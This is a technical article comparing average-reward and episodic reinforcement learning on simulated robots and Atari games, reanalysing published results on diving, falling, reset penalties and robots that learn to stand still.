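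That result is good evidence for their diagnosis. The algorithm, the resets and the robot were the same as before, so the continuing version had already been able to learn to hop. Changing the reward probably wouldn't have fixed a bug in the new critic update or a general weakness of learning without terminations. However, the episodic version had the lower average reward in most of the original runs, so a robot that now matches its returns has probably given up some reward per step.

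### Was this really average-reward learning?

Farrahi and Mahmood report average reward, but they state that their algorithm maximises discounted reward. Subtracting $\bar R$ makes the values easier to learn but doesn't remove the discount factor.

Discounted reward and average reward rank policies identically if the discounted value is averaged over all the states that each policy visits in the long run, because that average is exactly $r(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, as Wan and colleagues note. Soft Actor-Critic instead adjusts the action in each stored state towards whichever action has the highest discounted value from there, which can favour a quick gain over a better long-run rate.

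A robot trained without discounting might therefore dive more or less often, or find a faster way to hop. The disagreement between the scores doesn't depend on what such a robot would learn, because Farrahi and Mahmood measured both scores directly from the rewards their robot received.

*RVI-SAC* (Hisaki and Ono, 2024) is a version of Soft Actor-Critic that optimises average reward, with no discount factor. It connects each fall to the next fresh start in the same way. On Hopper, however, it automatically adjusts the penalty for falling, with a target of at most one fall per 1,000 steps. Its Hopper results therefore can't show whether a pure average-reward learner would dive if falls carried almost no penalty.

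The diagnosis also rests on one robot and one algorithm. The continuing version matched the episodic one on Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid as well, but the reward in those tests already included penalties for falling, so the scores don't show that these robots would have dived without the penalties.

Results on Hopper itself give some independent support. Wan and colleagues trained Soft Actor-Critic on a continuing version of Hopper with a penalty of 10 per reset and, in this comparison, no centring. Over 10,000 steps, the resulting policies averaged a reward of 4.20 per step and needed 52 resets, while policies trained on the episodic task averaged 3.96 and needed 11. That is roughly 190 steps and a return of 800 per attempt for the continuing policies, against 900 steps and 3,600 for the episodic ones. The reversal can therefore occur without the running average.

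The figure of 52 resets is uncertain, with a standard error of 25 over ten runs. But with a penalty of 1 the count was 50 and varied much less, and even with a penalty of 100 there were still 35 resets. Wan and colleagues attribute the extra resets to "aggressive actions" that earn more reward and fail more often. They don't describe a dive, and a robot that hops too fast and trips every second or two could produce similar numbers.

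## Five robots and six Atari games scored both ways

Wan and colleagues' Hopper figures come from a larger comparison, in which they trained each algorithm on a continuing and an episodic version of every task. This produced 38 pairs of policies across five robots and six Atari games. In 33 pairs, the policy trained on the continuing version had the higher average reward. But in 18 of those 33, its total reward per attempt, calculated from the published averages, would be lower than that of the policy trained on the episodic version.

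### One run is enough for both scores

The continuing and episodic versions of a task differed only in whether the agent tried to maximise all later rewards or just those up to the next reset. Neither version had a time limit. After training, Wan and colleagues ran every policy for 10,000 steps in the continuing version and recorded its average reward and number of resets. For Humanoid, 10,000 steps is 150 seconds of simulated time.

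A trained policy that no longer changes behaves in the same way whichever rewards count, so the same 10,000 steps can supply both scores. Wan and colleagues give the average reward but not the return. As Huang proved, the return is the average reward multiplied by the mean episode length, and the mean length is roughly 10,000 divided by the number of resets. So

$$\text{reward per attempt} \approx \frac{10{,}000 \times \text{average reward}}{\text{number of resets}} .$$

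The returns below can show how often trained agents end up in the region where the two scores disagree, but they don't test this formula because they all come from it.

Wan and colleagues used Soft Actor-Critic, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), TD3 and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) on the robots. DDPG has a single critic and a deterministic policy, so it adds noise to the actions during training. TD3 is a refinement of DDPG with two critics. PPO collects 2,048 steps with a fixed policy, updates the policy several times on those steps and then discards the data. On the Atari games, they used Soft Actor-Critic, PPO and Deep Q-Network (DQN), which estimates the value of every available joystick action and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. All of these algorithms maximise discounted reward in both versions of the task.

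Wan and colleagues trained each combination ten times, for 3 million steps on the robots and 5 million on the games. The penalty was 10 for each reset of a robot and 1 for each lost life in a game.

### The robots

The two ways of scoring disagree most for Soft Actor-Critic on Humanoid. The continuing policy averaged a reward of 8.01 per step and the episodic policy 6.16. A random policy gets about 4.6, mostly from the survival bonus, so the continuing policy beat random behaviour by more than twice as much as the episodic policy did. But it needed 163.5 resets in 10,000 steps, compared with 1.4 for the episodic policy.

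The continuing policy therefore fell about every 61 steps and earned about 490 between falls. The episodic policy would earn 6,160 in a standard 1,000-step attempt if it never fell, and averages a little under 6,000 counting its occasional falls. Its return is about twelve times the continuing policy's, although its average reward is 23% lower.

Sixty-one steps last 0.9 seconds. Without the survival bonus of 5, the average reward per step is about 3 for the continuing policy and 1.2 for the episodic one. Humanoid earns 1.25 for each metre per second of forward speed, so, ignoring the small penalties, the continuing policy moves at about 2.4 metres per second and the episodic one at about 0.9. The Farama Foundation gives the torso's starting height as 1.4 metres, and an attempt ends when the torso sinks below 1 metre. Under the continuing policy, then, the robot moves forward about two metres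 while its torso drops 40 centimetres, in under a second. That would fit a forward lunge like the dive Farrahi and Mahmood saw on Hopper, but we can't tell from the averages whether it is a deliberate-looking lunge or a very fast run that keeps failing.

The table gives the main results for the robots. If a policy had fewer than ten resets, its average attempt would last longer than the usual 1,000 steps, so the last two columns show what it would earn in 1,000 steps without a fall. These values are marked "up to".

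| Robot and algorithm | Average reward, continuing | Average reward, episodic | Resets, continuing | Resets, episodic | Reward per attempt, continuing (calculated) | Reward per attempt, episodic (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, Soft Actor-Critic | 8.01 | 6.16 | 163.5 | 1.4 | 490 | up to 6,160 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 7.92 | 5.67 | 111.6 | 0.4 | 710 | up to 5,670 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 7.65 | 5.30 | 171.5 | 66.0 | 450 | 800 |
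| Humanoid, DDPG | 6.12 | 5.68 | 330.9 | 43.6 | 180 | 1,300 |
| Hopper, Soft Actor-Critic | 4.20 | 3.96 | 52.3 | 11.0 | 800 | 3,600 |
| Walker2d, Soft Actor-Critic | 5.79 | 5.01 | 91.1 | 23.9 | 640 | 2,100 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4.59 | 5.40 | 22.3 | 2.3 | 2,100 | up to 5,400 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4.52 | 5.14 | 74.0 | 10.2 | 610 | 5,000 |
| Ant, Soft Actor-Critic | 7.22 | 4.75 | 2.6 | 1.1 | up to 7,220 | up to 4,750 |
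| Ant, DDPG | 7.24 | −0.42 | 21.3 | 23.5 | 3,400 | −180 |
| HalfCheetah, Soft Actor-Critic | 13.07 | 8.57 | 0.3 | 6.7 | up to 13,070 | up to 8,570 |

These average rewards appear to include the penalty of 10 per reset, since Wan and colleagues mention leaving it out only in a separate experiment. Removing the penalty would raise the reward per attempt by at most 10 and wouldn't change any ranking in the table.

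The two scores disagree on nine of the 20 pairs of robot policies. Four of the nine are on Humanoid, one for each algorithm, three are on Hopper, and two are on Walker2d. In all nine, the continuing policy has the higher average reward and the episodic policy has the higher return. With positive rewards, the opposite could have happened if the episodic policies had moved faster but fallen more often.

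The two scores rank the policies the same way in every HalfCheetah and Ant comparison. These policies usually needed fewer than ten resets in 10,000 steps, so in a standard task most attempts would run to the time limit and have the same length, which makes the rankings unlikely to differ. The one exception to the low reset counts is Ant with DDPG, where both policies needed more than 20, but their counts were similar, so their attempts had similar lengths. The episodic policy there also had a negative average reward, which puts it below the continuing policy on both scores.

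This result depends on the time limit. Without one, Soft Actor-Critic's continuing policy on Ant would earn about 28,000 before a reset and its episodic policy about 43,000, so the two scores would disagree. This is weak evidence, because the averages of 2.6 and 1.1 resets come from only 26 and 11 resets across ten runs. Removing the limit can also make the return infinite or undefined. TD3's episodic Humanoid policies needed 0.4 resets on average, or four resets across ten runs, so at least six of the ten never fell. We can't tell from 10,000 steps whether those six would eventually have fallen.

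A higher average reward also doesn't always come from taking more risks. The continuing policy had the higher average reward in 16 of the 20 robot pairs, and in six of those it also needed fewer resets than the episodic policy. On HalfCheetah with Soft Actor-Critic, it earned one and a half times as much reward per step and hardly ever flipped over. In these six pairs, the continuing version produced better policies, at least on average, so they provide no evidence about a trade-off between speed and falling.

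### What the averages can hide

The calculation divides one average over ten runs by another, which gives the reward per attempt with the attempts from all ten runs pooled. This can differ from the average of each run's reward per attempt, because a run with many resets contributes more attempts to the pool. One bad run can therefore dominate the result.

Hopper with DDPG is probably the pair where this matters most. The continuing policy averaged 4.10 per step with 54.3 resets, and the episodic policy averaged 3.11 with 71.2. The formula gives about 755 per attempt for the continuing policy and 437 for the episodic one, so the continuing policy appears to win on both scores. But the episodic policy's reset count has a standard error of 55. Nine runs with 16 resets each and a tenth with 568 would produce that mean and standard error, and the tenth run would account for 80% of the attempts.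 At the average reward of 3.11, a run with 16 resets would earn about 1,900 per attempt, so in a typical run the episodic policy would score far higher per attempt than the continuing policy.

The actual runs may have looked different, but this pair shouldn't count as evidence that the two scores agree on Hopper. The Humanoid result for Soft Actor-Critic is much more reliable, because its reset counts have standard errors of 2.8 and 0.5.

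A smaller error comes from the end of the run. After 10,000 steps the last attempt is usually unfinished, so its rewards count but its reset doesn't. The formula therefore tends to overestimate the return when there are few resets. With five resets and half an attempt left over, the result is 10% too high. Where the average attempt is close to 1,000 steps, as for Walker2d's episodic PPO policy, a time limit would also lower the return by cutting off the longest attempts. Neither correction would reverse the big differences in the table.

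### The Atari games

The averages in the Atari comparison count scoring events rather than game points, because they use clipped rewards. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced this clipping, which changes every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. Scores vary greatly between games, and clipping allowed the same learning rate to work on several of them. The paper still evaluated its agents on the unmodified games.

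Castro points out that, with clipped rewards, the agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost counts the same as eating a pellet, although the ghost is worth several times as many points. A policy with a higher clipped return may therefore have a lower game score.

The results for DQN are in the next table, with average reward multiplied by 100 for readability.

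| Game | Reward per 100 steps, continuing | Reward per 100 steps, episodic | Resets, continuing | Resets, episodic | Reward per attempt, continuing (calculated) | Reward per attempt, episodic (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 2.11 | 1.99 | 16.2 | 4.9 | 13 | 41 |
| Space Invaders | 4.13 | 3.66 | 24.2 | 12.8 | 17 | 29 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 14.32 | 12.58 | 54.1 | 32.2 | 26 | 39 |
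| Seaquest | 8.47 | 4.55 | 24.8 | 10.6 | 34 | 43 |
| Pong | 1.01 | 0.88 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 20.2 | 19.6 |
| Breakout | 3.10 | 3.31 | 77.8 | 29.5 | 4 | 11 |

The two measures disagree most clearly on BeamRider, a shooting game. The continuing policy scored 6% more per step but needed 3.3 times as many resets, so its attempts were less than a third as long. It earned about 13 per attempt, compared with 41 for the other policy. Both reset counts varied little between runs.

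On Seaquest, another shooting game, the continuing policy earned 86% more per step but needed 2.3 times as many resets. The episodic policy still has a slightly higher return because its attempts last longer. The continuing policy's reset count has a standard error of 6.2, and if the count were lower by that amount, the continuing policy would be ahead on both scores.

On Ms. Pac-Man with Soft Actor-Critic, the continuing policy earned 37% more reward per step and needed only 24% more resets, so it did better on both scores, with about 36 per attempt against 32. With DQN on the same game, it earned 14% more per step but needed 68% more resets, so the scores disagree.

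The scores disagree in nine of the 18 Atari pairs (four with DQN, three with Soft Actor-Critic and two with PPO). As with the robots, the continuing policy has the higher average reward and the episodic policy has the higher return in every disagreement. Some of these gaps are small. For instance, PPO's two Breakout policies averaged 3.18 and 3.14 per 100 steps, with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.13, so their order on average reward could easily be due to chance.

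The meaning of "attempt" is less clear in these games. A *Breakout* player has five lives, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. The episodic Breakout policy trained with Soft Actor-Critic was reset 202.8 times in 10,000 steps, or about once every 49 steps. If a reset came only after the fifth life, each life would have lasted about ten steps, which seems too short even for a bad player. The resets may therefore follow each lost life, in which case the Breakout figures are rewards per life rather than per game.

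The lost-life penalty lowers both policies' reward by the same amount, which is 1 for an attempt that lasts one life or 5 for a full game of Breakout. Adding it back would narrow the relative gap between the policies but not change their order.

### Pong, Breakout and Walker2d

Pong has no lives. A game ends when either side reaches 21 points, and the agent receives 1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it concedes, as *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes. The return therefore can't exceed 21, and clipping doesn't change the rewards.

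A diving robot ends its attempt early and keeps the reward it has already collected, but a Pong player can end a game early only by winning or losing 21 points quickly. A player that already wins nearly every point can hardly increase its return, so it can raise its average reward mainly by winning sooner. This is roughly what happened with DQN. The continuing policy took about 2,000 steps per game and the episodic one about 2,200, while their returns of 20.2 and 19.6 are too close to rank with any confidence.

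The scores could still disagree if risky shots ended rallies sooner but lost a few points. But a player already near the maximum return can gain only a little more by playing safe.

The other two algorithms lost at Pong. With Soft Actor-Critic, the continuing policy averaged a reward of −0.48 per 100 steps and the episodic policy −0.56. The continuing policy also had shorter games, with 4.8 resets against 3.9, so it lost less per game, about 10 points against 14. With PPO, the games were nearly equal in length and the continuing policy again did better on both scores.

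On Breakout, DQN's episodic policy had both the higher average reward and the longer attempts, so its return must also be higher. But its lead in average reward is only 0.21 per 100 steps, with standard errors of 0.45 and 0.30, so this may not be a real exception to the usual pattern. If the continuing policy were slightly ahead on average reward, the episodic policy's longer attempts would still give it the higher return, and the two scores would disagree.

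The Breakout reset counts are also very uneven, with standard errors of 22 and 16. This may be partly because the game stays frozen at the start and after each lost life until the player presses the fire button, a behavior described in the Farama Foundation's *Environments* documentation. With no time limit, a policy that never pressed the button would stay in one endless episode, with no resets and an average reward of zero. A few runs that spent a long time in this state could pull the average number of resets down, but the published averages don't show whether any did.

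The result for PPO on Walker2d is harder to attribute to chance. The episodic policy averaged a reward of 5.14 per step and needed 10 resets, while the continuing policy averaged 4.52 and needed 74. The gap in reward is more than twice its standard error. TD3 gave a similar result on the same robot. By the formula, average reward and episodic return again cannot disagree, because the episodic policies earned more per step and stayed up longer.

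The continuing policies did worse on average reward, the score that continuing training is supposed to favour. PPO and TD3 found policies with a higher average reward in episodic training, so the continuing runs must have failed to find the best policy. A poorly chosen reset penalty may be part of the reason, because PPO's continuing policies also reached about 5.2 per step when Wan and colleagues raised the penalty to 100.

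## A humanoid that gains episodic return from average-reward training

In every disagreement in the last section, the policy trained on the continuing version had the lower return. Zhang and Ross found the opposite on Humanoid. Their average-reward agent learned to run without falling, and on attempts of up to 1,000 steps its undiscounted return was 50.1% higher than that of an agent trained on discounted reward. When they let attempts last up to 10,000 steps, its return was 913% higher, about ten times as high.

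### From TRPO to average-reward TRPO

They started from Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a 2015 algorithm that learns in rounds. In each round the robot takes 5,000 steps with a fixed policy. The algorithm then uses a critic's estimates of each state's value to calculate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. It makes actions with positive advantages more likely but limits how far the action probabilities can move in one round.

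In its simplest form, the advantage in TRPO is

$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) .$$

Average-reward TRPO uses

$$A = r - \bar R + V(s') - V(s) ,$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean reward over the round. (Both algorithms actually combine such estimates over many steps.) There is no discount factor, so a reward counts the same however late it arrives. Farrahi and Mahmood's algorithm also subtracts an average but keeps the discount factor, so Zhang and Ross's is closer to true average-reward learning.

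Setting $\gamma = 1$ in TRPO wouldn't give the same algorithm, because the values in an endless task would grow without limit. The average-reward algorithm subtracts the average, so $V$ measures only how much more reward than average the robot can expect from a given state.

The limit on policy changes needed a new justification. The theory behind TRPO guarantees a minimum improvement in discounted return, but Zhang and Ross show that the guarantee becomes meaningless as $\gamma$ approaches 1. They prove a replacement for average reward:

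$$r(\pi') - r(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}[A] - 2\xi\,\mathbb{E}[D(\pi', \pi)] .$$

Here $\pi$ is the old policy, $\pi'$ is the new one, and $D$ is the distance between their action probabilities. Both expectations are over the states that the old policy visits. The factor $\xi$ grows with Kemeny's constant, the average number of steps a policy needs to reach a state drawn at random from its long-run distribution. If a robot passes through its usual states quickly, this constant is small, and a slightly different policy will visit nearly the same states, so data from the old policy are a good guide to the new one. Computing $\xi$ for a simulated humanoid is impractical, so the working algorithm uses a fixed limit on the policy change and does not guarantee improvement.

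When the robot falls in training, it incurs a reset cost of 100 and carries on from a new starting state. The advantage of the action that led to the fall is therefore

$$A = r - 100 - \bar R + V(s_{\text{start}}) - V(s) .$$

The cost applies only in training. In the tests, a fall ends the attempt and the robot simply earns nothing more.

### A lead that grows with the time limit

Zhang and Ross trained agents on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid for 10 million steps, with ten random seeds for each. Every 100,000 steps, they ran ten test runs with the randomness in the policy switched off and added up the rewards without discounting. They also trained TRPO agents with several discount factors and compared the best of these with the average-reward agent.

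TRPO with its best discount factor did as well as the average-reward version on HalfCheetah, which cannot fall, but much worse on Ant and Humanoid.

The Humanoid agents differed most in how long they stayed upright. In one test run per seed, all ten average-reward agents completed 10,000 steps, or two and a half minutes of simulated time. The discounted agents' runs ranged from 108 to 4,806 steps, with a median of 452.5 steps, a little under seven seconds.

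This explains why the lead grew so much with the time limit. A robot that never falls earns about ten times as much when the limit rises from 1,000 to 10,000 steps. If the average-reward agents' return rose tenfold, the two published percentages imply that the discounted agents' return rose by only about half, because most of their attempts had already ended.

The discounted agents may still have earned more per step. Zhang and Ross plot the speed of the best discounted run, which was faster at the start than the average-reward run with the same seed but also more erratic. On average, the average-reward agents' runs were 11.3 times as long as the discounted agents' mean of 883 steps, but their return was only 10.1 times as high, so the discounted agents would have earned about 12% more per step. This estimate is very rough because it combines figures from different test runs and the mean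 of 883 has a standard error of about 420. We therefore can't tell which agent would have had the higher average reward if each fall had led to a restart without penalty. The gain in return is much larger than this uncertainty.

### Why the two objectives agreed

Under average reward, a policy that falls every $L$ steps loses an average of $100/L$ per step to the reset cost. The Humanoid that fell every 61 steps in Wan and colleagues' experiments would lose 1.64 per step, and would have to run 1.3 metres per second faster to make up for it. A robot that falls every 450 steps would lose only 0.22 per step, which it could make up for by running 0.18 metres per second faster.

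The penalty therefore lowers average reward much more for a policy that keeps diving than for one that occasionally trips, but it doesn't always make diving the worse choice. If Wan and colleagues had scored their two Soft Actor-Critic policies with a penalty of 100 instead of 10, the fall-prone policy would still have led in average reward, though by about 0.4 per step instead of 1.85.

Once a policy stops falling, every episode runs to the time limit, so average reward and episodic return can no longer disagree. All ten average-reward agents seem to have reached this point.

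The discounted agents had a different problem, because discounting gave little weight to distant falls. TRPO did best on Humanoid with $\gamma = 0.95$, which makes a reward 100 steps away, or one and a half seconds ahead, count for 0.6% of an immediate one. The penalty of 100 for a fall at that distance then counts for about 0.6, less than the 1.25 the agent gains by running one metre per second faster for a single step. The agent still has a strong reason to avoid a fall a few steps away, but by then it may be too late to recover.

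A higher discount factor would make distant falls count for more, but it didn't improve TRPO. Zhang and Ross give several possible reasons, including noisier gradient estimates and slower convergence. Wan and colleagues found a similar problem when they raised $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999. On one continuing version of Humanoid, their four algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their lead over a random policy, and on another they lost between 3% and 26%.

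Average reward therefore helps here partly by giving the algorithm an undiscounted objective it can learn from. Episodic return, the score Zhang and Ross report, is also undiscounted, but training on it directly would mean using TRPO with $\gamma = 1$.

### Training TRPO with and without the reset cost

In the main comparison, TRPO also received a penalty of 100 for each fall and then continued from a new start. Researchers don't normally train TRPO this way, so the set-up might have held it back. To check, Zhang and Ross trained it again in the standard way, in which a fall ends the episode and carries no extra penalty. It performed about as well as before, and average-reward TRPO still outperformed it by a wide margin.

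Zhang and Ross take the similarity as further evidence that the reset scheme doesn't change the goal of the task. On Humanoid, though, the similarity may depend on the size of the penalty. Suppose the robot earns about 6 per step, mostly from its survival bonus. At $\gamma = 0.95$, staying upright is then worth $6/(1-0.95) = 120$. A robot that falls loses roughly that amount in standard training, while under the reset scheme it loses 100 and has a slower start. The two incentives happen to be nearly equal here, but they would have differed greatly with a penalty of 1.

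The reset scheme can't be the whole explanation, because TRPO used the same scheme in the control and still fell. But the control varies the scheme only for TRPO, so it can't show how much the penalty contributed to the average-reward agent's performance. Zhang and Ross did find that their results changed little across the penalties they tried.

### Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic

Other researchers soon converted more algorithms to average reward. In *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Trust Region Methods* (2021), Ma, Tang and colleagues converted PPO and found that the average-reward version beat discounted PPO on most of the simulated robots. In *Off-Policy Average Reward Actor-Critic with Deterministic Policy Search* (2023), Saxena et al. converted DDPG and compared its average reward with that of earlier average-reward algorithms. According to Hisaki and Ono, Saxena et al.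 used tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where return and average reward give the same ranking on the standard locomotion tasks.

*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) removes the discount factor from Soft Actor-Critic and instead subtracts an estimate of the average reward, including the bonus for randomness. Adding the same constant to every value doesn't affect whether the critics' equations hold, so all the values can drift up or down together during training. To prevent this, the algorithm continually subtracts the critic's estimate for an arbitrary reference point, where every number describing the state and action is zero.

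A fall again leads to a penalty and a restart, but the penalty now scales with the rewards. It is a slow-moving average of ten times the mean reward in recent batches of data, so a fall subtracts about as much reward as ten ordinary steps add. The penalty is 60 for a Humanoid that earns 6 per step and 30 for a Hopper that earns 3. Adamczyk and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty of 100 can't suit tasks with different reward scales. They call the best choice of penalty an open question.

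They trained agents on all six standard robots, with 20 seeds for each, and reported the average return over ten test episodes. Their algorithm learned faster and finished with higher returns than average-reward TRPO and the converted versions of PPO and DDPG. Return was a demanding measure because a Hopper that dived would have scored badly on it.

In this comparison, the older algorithms largely failed on Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, which is hard to reconcile with the ten Humanoids that ran for 10,000 steps. The two groups used different versions of the robot tasks, which could explain the discrepancy. Training length could also explain it, because Zhang and Ross trained for 10 million steps and an algorithm that discards its data after every round needs many training steps.

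### Comparisons with discounted Soft Actor-Critic

In a supplement, Adamczyk and colleagues also compared their algorithm with the original discounted one, Soft Actor-Critic, and got higher returns on the robots they tested. They used a standard library's version of Soft Actor-Critic and describe no reset penalty for it, so the comparison seems to change both the objective and the treatment of falls. Hisaki and Ono separated the two by giving discounted Soft Actor-Critic the same automatic reset penalty as their own average-reward version, which still earned more on all four robots that can fall.

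This complication doesn't arise on Swimmer because no algorithm needs a reset penalty there. Adamczyk and colleagues ran discounted Soft Actor-Critic on Swimmer with 30 seeds per setting. Its returns were low at the usual $\gamma$ of 0.99. It could solve the task with a carefully tuned discount factor, but its performance was very sensitive to the value chosen. Hisaki and Ono needed $\gamma = 0.999$ on Swimmer, a setting that did worse than 0.99 on every other robot. The average-reward versions of Soft Actor-Critic did well on Swimmer without this tuning.

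HalfCheetah is an equally clean test, but average reward has no clear advantage there. Zhang and Ross found a tie, and Hisaki and Ono's algorithm did worse than discounted Soft Actor-Critic with its best discount factor. *EVAL* (2025), by the same four researchers as *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, says earlier studies found average-reward algorithms superior on these robots, which is true of most of the comparisons but not all.

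| Work | Score reported | What a fall leads to in training | Result against discounted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ross | Return over up to 1,000 and 10,000 steps | Penalty of 100, then a restart | Higher on Ant and Humanoid, equal on HalfCheetah |
| Hisaki and Ono | Return over up to 1,000 steps, and average reward | Automatically adjusted penalty, then a restart | Equal or higher, except on HalfCheetah |
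| Adamczyk and colleagues | Return over ten test episodes | Penalty of about ten steps' reward, then a restart | Higher on the robots tested |

Training on average reward does not by itself lower the episodic return. But every high return in the table came from either a robot that cannot fall or an agent that was penalized for falling, and in most cases it was compared with an agent with a short horizon. These results are consistent with the diving Hopper, which received almost no penalty for falling. They also don't show that average reward would beat an undiscounted episodic objective if someone found a reliable way to train on one.

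Repeated falling can even help an agent learn. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (2025), a report on a robotics competition, describes an average-reward algorithm related to PPO that controls a double pendulum, two linked rods that the agent must swing up and balance. The algorithm's objective includes a bonus for randomness, which is larger when the pendulum hangs low. The agent therefore endlessly lets the pendulum drop and swings it up again. According to the report, this variety makes the controller robust.

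### Unstable estimates of the average reward

An average-reward agent can also earn a low return because its estimate of the average reward is inaccurate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) studies algorithms that update this estimate from the critic's errors. The error can be defined as either the gap between the critic's target and its prediction, or the change in the prediction after the update divided by the step size. The two are always equal when the values are stored in a table, but they can differ widely in a neural network, because an update for one state also changes the predictions for others.

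The usual method uses the first kind of error to update the estimate of the average reward. Any discrepancy between the two errors then accumulates over updates, and the faulty estimate distorts the critic's targets. On Breakout, this could make the estimate diverge. When Rojas and Lee used the second kind of error instead, the estimate was much more stable, and the agent earned more reward per episode early in training. Their Breakout experiment compared versions of the same average-reward algorithm and did not include a discounted algorithm.

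Average-reward TRPO avoids this problem by taking the plain mean of the rewards in each round. It can do that because all its data come from the current policy, unlike the data in Soft Actor-Critic or DQN.

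## When standing still scores well

The diving Hopper lost return because it moved too recklessly. A robot can also fail by hardly moving, yet still score fairly well. Under episodic return, this usually happens because the robot earns a survival bonus for staying upright. Under average reward, it can happen in tasks with a goal, where an agent may earn more by staying at or near the goal than by doing the task again.

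### What a motionless robot earns

A robot that stands still for a full 1,000-step episode earns only its survival bonus. That gives a return of about 1,000 on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and about 5,000 on Humanoid, less a small penalty for the motor commands that keep it balanced. On HalfCheetah and Swimmer, a motionless robot earns nothing.

On Hopper, 1,000 is about a quarter of the Farama Foundation's threshold of 3,800. On Humanoid, standing gets a robot much closer to a good score. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) objected to the thresholds that earlier researchers had used for Humanoid, and used 6,000 instead. Gu and colleagues had used 2,500, which a robot gets by standing for 500 steps. Rajeswaran and colleagues had used 5,280. With the current reward weights, a robot that stands until the end and then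 topples forward gets slightly more than 5,000. Each metre of forward movement adds about 83, so a robot that stays up and drifts forward by 3.4 metres in 15 seconds would reach 5,280.

Hopping or walking for 1,000 steps without falling scores higher than standing still on both measures, because the robot earns the same bonus plus a reward for speed. But a learner rarely goes directly from standing to walking well.

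### Why a learner can get stuck there

Suppose a robot can already stand for 1,000 steps, and a change in its policy makes it move forward at speed $v$ but fall after $L$ steps. If we ignore the penalty for motor commands, its return improves only if

$$(b + w_v v)\,L > 1{,}000\,b, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad v > \frac{b}{w_v}\left(\frac{1{,}000}{L} - 1\right),$$

where $b$ is the survival bonus and $w_v$ is the weight on speed. Under average reward with instant restarts, the bonus amounts to a penalty of $b$ per fall, so the robot only needs

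$$v > \frac{b}{w_v L}.$$

The table gives the speeds, in metres per second, at which moving and falling begins to beat standing still.

| Steps before the fall | Hopper, by return | Humanoid, by return | Hopper, by average reward | Humanoid, by average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 500 | 1 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 200 | 4 | 16 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 9 | 36 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

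A Humanoid that stands still earns 5,000 per episode, or 5 per step. One that walks at 1 metre per second and falls after 200 steps earns only about 1,250 per episode, but its average reward is higher, at about 6.2 per step. To match the return from standing still before falling at 200 steps, it would have to run at 16 metres per second, which is faster than any human sprinter. Early in training, episodic return therefore ranks standing still higher, while average reward ranks higher the behaviour that might develop into walking.

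Humanoid's speeds are four times Hopper's because its ratio of bonus to speed weight is four times as high. Ant has the same ratio as Hopper, but its action penalty makes clumsy movement even less attractive.

A robot can escape this trap by shuffling forward without ever falling. At any speed, it scores higher than a motionless robot as long as the reward for moving exceeds the penalty for its motor commands. Whether the learner gets stuck depends on how often a small policy change leads to a shuffle and how often it leads to a fall, which can't be determined from the formula.

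### Robots that did stand still

Mania and colleagues saw this happen with a simple learning method. Their policy multiplies the robot's state by a table of weights to get the motor commands, and uses no neural network or randomness. In each round, the method draws several random changes to the weights. It runs one attempt with each change added and another with the same change subtracted, then shifts the weights towards the changes that raised the total reward. A change that makes the robot fall early produces a low total, so the search moves away from it, even if the robot was about to take its first step.

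With the standard rewards, the search found policies that made the robots stand still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues call these policies "likely local optima", meaning that every small change makes the return worse although a much better policy exists elsewhere. They removed the survival bonus from the training reward but kept it in the tests. A motionless robot earned nothing in training, so even a short stumble forward improved the return. Their best Humanoid policies trained this way averaged returns above 11,500 in the tests, more than twice what standing still earns.

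Leaving the bonus out altogether can also hurt performance. *Learning to Locomote* trained a two-legged walker with TD3 in another simulator, PyBullet, using survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 and ten runs per setting. The test scores excluded the bonus, so the walker couldn't do well just by standing. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With a bonus of 5, the walker learned to balance but never stepped forward. With no bonus, it tended to fall forward, because discovering a basic walk was too hard.

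The discount factor of 0.99 in that experiment helps explain the pattern. For a robot that can stand indefinitely, a bonus of 5 per step adds up to 500 after discounting, and the robot loses all of it if it falls. With a bonus of 1 it loses 100, and with no bonus it loses only the reward for the speed it would have maintained.

The two results may differ because the algorithms explore differently. Mania and colleagues suspect that the designers added the bonus to help policies with random actions, which keep the robot moving anyway. TD3 adds random noise to every action during training, so its walker may need a stronger incentive to stay upright. Random search changes the weights once before each attempt and adds no noise during it. It also compares undiscounted totals, so distance covered late in an attempt counts fully. But the simulators and robots also differed, and neither study isolates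 the cause.

How the policy controls the motors also affects how easily a robot learns to stand still. In most of these tasks, the policy sets the turning force at each joint directly. *Learning to Locomote* also tested a set-up in which the policy chooses a target angle for each joint and a low-level controller supplies the force. A robot can then stand by choosing the same angles at every step, which is easy to learn and earns the full bonus. The two-legged walker had the most trouble with this. The remedy was to start its attempts from more varied poses for the first 180,000 steps, so that it had to learn a basic gait before training continued from the usual pose.

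Wan and colleagues' results contain a milder case. Their episodic TD3 policy averaged a reward of 5.67 per step on Humanoid, but 5 of that, or 88%, came from the bonus, which it could have earned by standing still. Ignoring the penalties, the remaining 0.67 corresponds to walking at about half a metre per second.

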